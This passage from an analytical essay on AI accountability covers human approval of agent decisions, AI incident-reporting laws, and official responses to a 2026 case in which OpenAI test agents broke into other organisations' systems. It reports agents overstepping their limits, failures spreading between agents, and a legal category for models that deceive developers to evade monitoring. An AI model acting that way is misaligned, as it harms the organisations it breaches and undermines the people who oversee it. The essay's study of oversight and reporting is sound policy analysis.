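The five-day doubling time is an invented figure, and the result is very sensitive to it. If the harm doubled every 60 days instead, the total after 30 days would be about $360,000, not much more than with no growth. Narayanan and Kapoor's claim about slow adoption matters most here. When they wrote in 2025, they had found no examples of rapid AI adoption in highly consequential tasks, and they treat the speed of adoption as a key measure to watch.

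Slow adoption is less reassuring once many organisations depend on the same model, because a faulty update could affect all of them on the same day. Agents can also spread a failure among themselves quickly, as they did in a test at OpenAI. One test is not enough to establish how fast failures usually grow, but it shows that the time available to correct one can be shorter than any legal deadline.

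### Approving more than anyone can read

Many organisations hope to catch failures early by having a person approve whatever an agent does. Romanchuk and Bondar (2026), in *The Responsibility Vacuum*, argue that this stops working when agents produce decisions faster than people can understand them. The paper focuses mainly on software companies, where agents write code, automated checks test it and a human reviewer approves it.

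They define a *responsibility vacuum* as a situation in which an irreversible decision takes effect even though nobody has both the authority to approve it and the capacity to understand it. Capacity means being able to work out, in the time available, what went into the decision, how the system reached it and how it could go wrong.

Suppose the booking clerk has to approve 900 bookings a day. If she works eight hours and needs four minutes to read each letter, she can properly check only 120. Approving all 900 would leave her 32 seconds for each.

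Romanchuk and Bondar argue that when the rate at which agents generate decisions exceeds people's capacity to verify them by some ratio, careful review turns into a ritual. The reviewer relies on signals such as a green tick from an automated check. Her approval looks the same in the records whether or not she read anything. After a failure, she points to the automated checks, which relied on the agent's own report that its work was finished. Investigators who follow this chain never reach anyone who both approved the decision and understood it.

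The argument depends on five assumptions:

1. The agents' output can outgrow any fixed human capacity.
2. A person has to approve each decision formally.
3. Nobody is responsible for whole batches of decisions.
4. The organisation values speed over careful checking.
5. Authority attaches to individual decisions and not to the system.

Romanchuk and Bondar describe three ways an organisation can avoid this problem by dropping one of these assumptions. It can slow the agents down to a pace people can follow. It can make someone responsible for batches of decisions or for the whole system. Or it can let the system decide by itself and accept liability for the results.

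The paper has no data of its own. It calls its software examples "schematic" and says that the vacuum follows from its assumptions and "does not require empirical validation". For any fixed number of reviewers, some volume of work is too much, but that does not tell us how many companies have reached this volume, and the paper does not measure the critical ratio.

Romanchuk and Bondar cite a 2025 interview study that found responsibility for monitoring AI in healthcare was fragmented, and an official report on the flash crash as a historical parallel. Both sources suggest that the problem is real, but neither tests Romanchuk and Bondar's explanation of it.

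Their most surprising claim is that adding automated checks makes the vacuum worse, because reviewers who get no extra time will read the results of the checks and look less at the work itself. This is a claim about how people behave, so it needs evidence. They cite established research on overreliance on automation, but nothing that measures how such checks affect people who review agents' work.

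OpenAI's experience suggests that automated checks can help a great deal even if they leave people understanding less. Nobody could have read all the messages its agents exchanged, yet OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have raised the alarm before the breach. A patient would presumably prefer an automated check that catches her letter to a clerk who understands a few letters well but does not read hers.

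A responsibility vacuum also need not be a responsibility gap. Perhaps no one at the hospital understood the patient's booking, but a manager decided that the agent would make nine hundred bookings a day and that one clerk would approve them. The manager could understand that arrangement and could have changed it. In Veluwenkamp and Hindriks's terms, the hospital has a control gap that the manager could have closed.

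The clerk could do so with a version of Romanchuk and Bondar's second option. If the priority box doesn't match the text in 45 of the day's letters, she can read those in three hours and spend another hour on 15 letters picked at random from the rest. Somebody has to be responsible for the rule that selects the 45 and change it if mistakes keep appearing in the random sample.

### Duties to report

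Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the AI Incident Database, the best-known collection of AI failures, draws on news stories. It is therefore likely to miss any failure that no journalist hears about, such as a late scan. Narayanan and Kapoor support mandatory reporting of harmful events and legal protection for whistleblowers. Lawmakers have begun to impose reporting duties, mostly on the companies that build the most powerful models.

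California, New York and Illinois have passed laws of this kind, which the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares. California's law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026, and Illinois's, SB 315, starts in 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). As enacted, SB 53 gives a developer 15 days from discovering a "critical safety incident" to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services, and 24 hours to alert an authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

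New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and sets the 72-hour deadline. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). Covered developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also register with the state and publish a safety framework. Chip Dispatch reports that fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

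The weakness of these duties is their focus on disasters. New York defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than fifty people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The law also covers loss of control of a model or theft of its weights, but only if this kills or injures someone. The agents that broke into Hugging Face injured nobody, so the break-in would not qualify on any of these grounds.

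Another category in California's law might fit better. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour. But OpenAI could argue that its agents never came close to causing a catastrophe. Aviation's reporting scheme gets much of its value from near misses, which these state laws often let companies keep to themselves.

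The European Union's AI Act has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents since August 2025. Its rules for "high-risk" systems, such as AI that selects job applicants or decides who is eligible for public benefits, were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them until December 2027 at the earliest. For now, the Act's reporting duty applies more readily to the firm that trains a powerful model than to the firm that builds a high-risk product with it. Yet in a case like the hospital's, the second firm and its customers would probably be the first to see the harm.

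Bot Mutiny adds that New York has exempted the incident reports from its public records law. Secrecy may make companies more candid, as anonymity does for pilots. But pilots can read the lessons from other pilots' mistakes, while labs cannot learn from each other's reports if those stay in government files. California's SB 53 goes partway towards aviation's approach by requiring the state to publish anonymised summaries from 2027.

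A regulator also needs staff who can understand the reports. Governor Kathy Hochul announced the first full-time hire for New York's AI oversight office only in September 2026 (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). In November the state's attorney general set up a separate unit to enforce the RAISE Act (EconoTimes, 2026, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*). It is still unknown whether these teams can follow up a technical report within days, when a failure may be growing.

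### After the summer of 2026

California and New York had passed their laws before AI agents broke into other organisations' systems in the summer of 2026. US officials first responded mostly by investigating. Nguyen and colleagues list inquiries by a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission, a coalition of state attorneys general, and the attorneys general of California, Alabama, Montana and Florida. These inquiries can force OpenAI to explain itself, which strengthens accountability. But with so many investigators, each may leave it to another to ask what should change.

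Australia has gone further towards new rules. Its government ordered a review after learning that the OpenAI agent had entered the health portal, and on 10 November it accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations. The Express Tribune's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026) describes mandatory reporting as settled, but according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026), the review recommended only that the government "consider" mandatory reporting with deadlines.

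If Australia adopts the duty, it could be much broader than New York's, because the recommendation includes misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents caused by agents, even if no one is hurt. White reports in *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* that the government also plans to require risk assessments and evaluation of models by third parties. An outside evaluator could look for faults that a developer has little reason to find. None of these requirements is in force yet.

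Australia is also considering a "failure to prevent" offence. Offences of this type usually make an organisation guilty if it did not take reasonable steps to stop a wrong, so prosecutors do not need to find a senior manager who knew about it. That would suit a case like OpenAI's, where the warnings were divided among several teams. But the government published the review's recommendations without its findings, so other companies and agencies cannot learn from it what went wrong.

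Spangler reports that New York's governor has said the state might require AI safeguards such as a "kill switch". A switch would help only if someone had the authority to use it and knew when to. OpenAI could already have stopped its test after the June alert, but its staff decided not to.

OpenAI itself made the quickest change when it began using a new monitor in August, within weeks of the attack. A company can act this fast because it controls the system and already has the records. It can remove the monitor just as fast if the monitor becomes expensive or inconvenient, unless a regulator, an insurer or the prospect of paying damages gives the company a reason to keep it.
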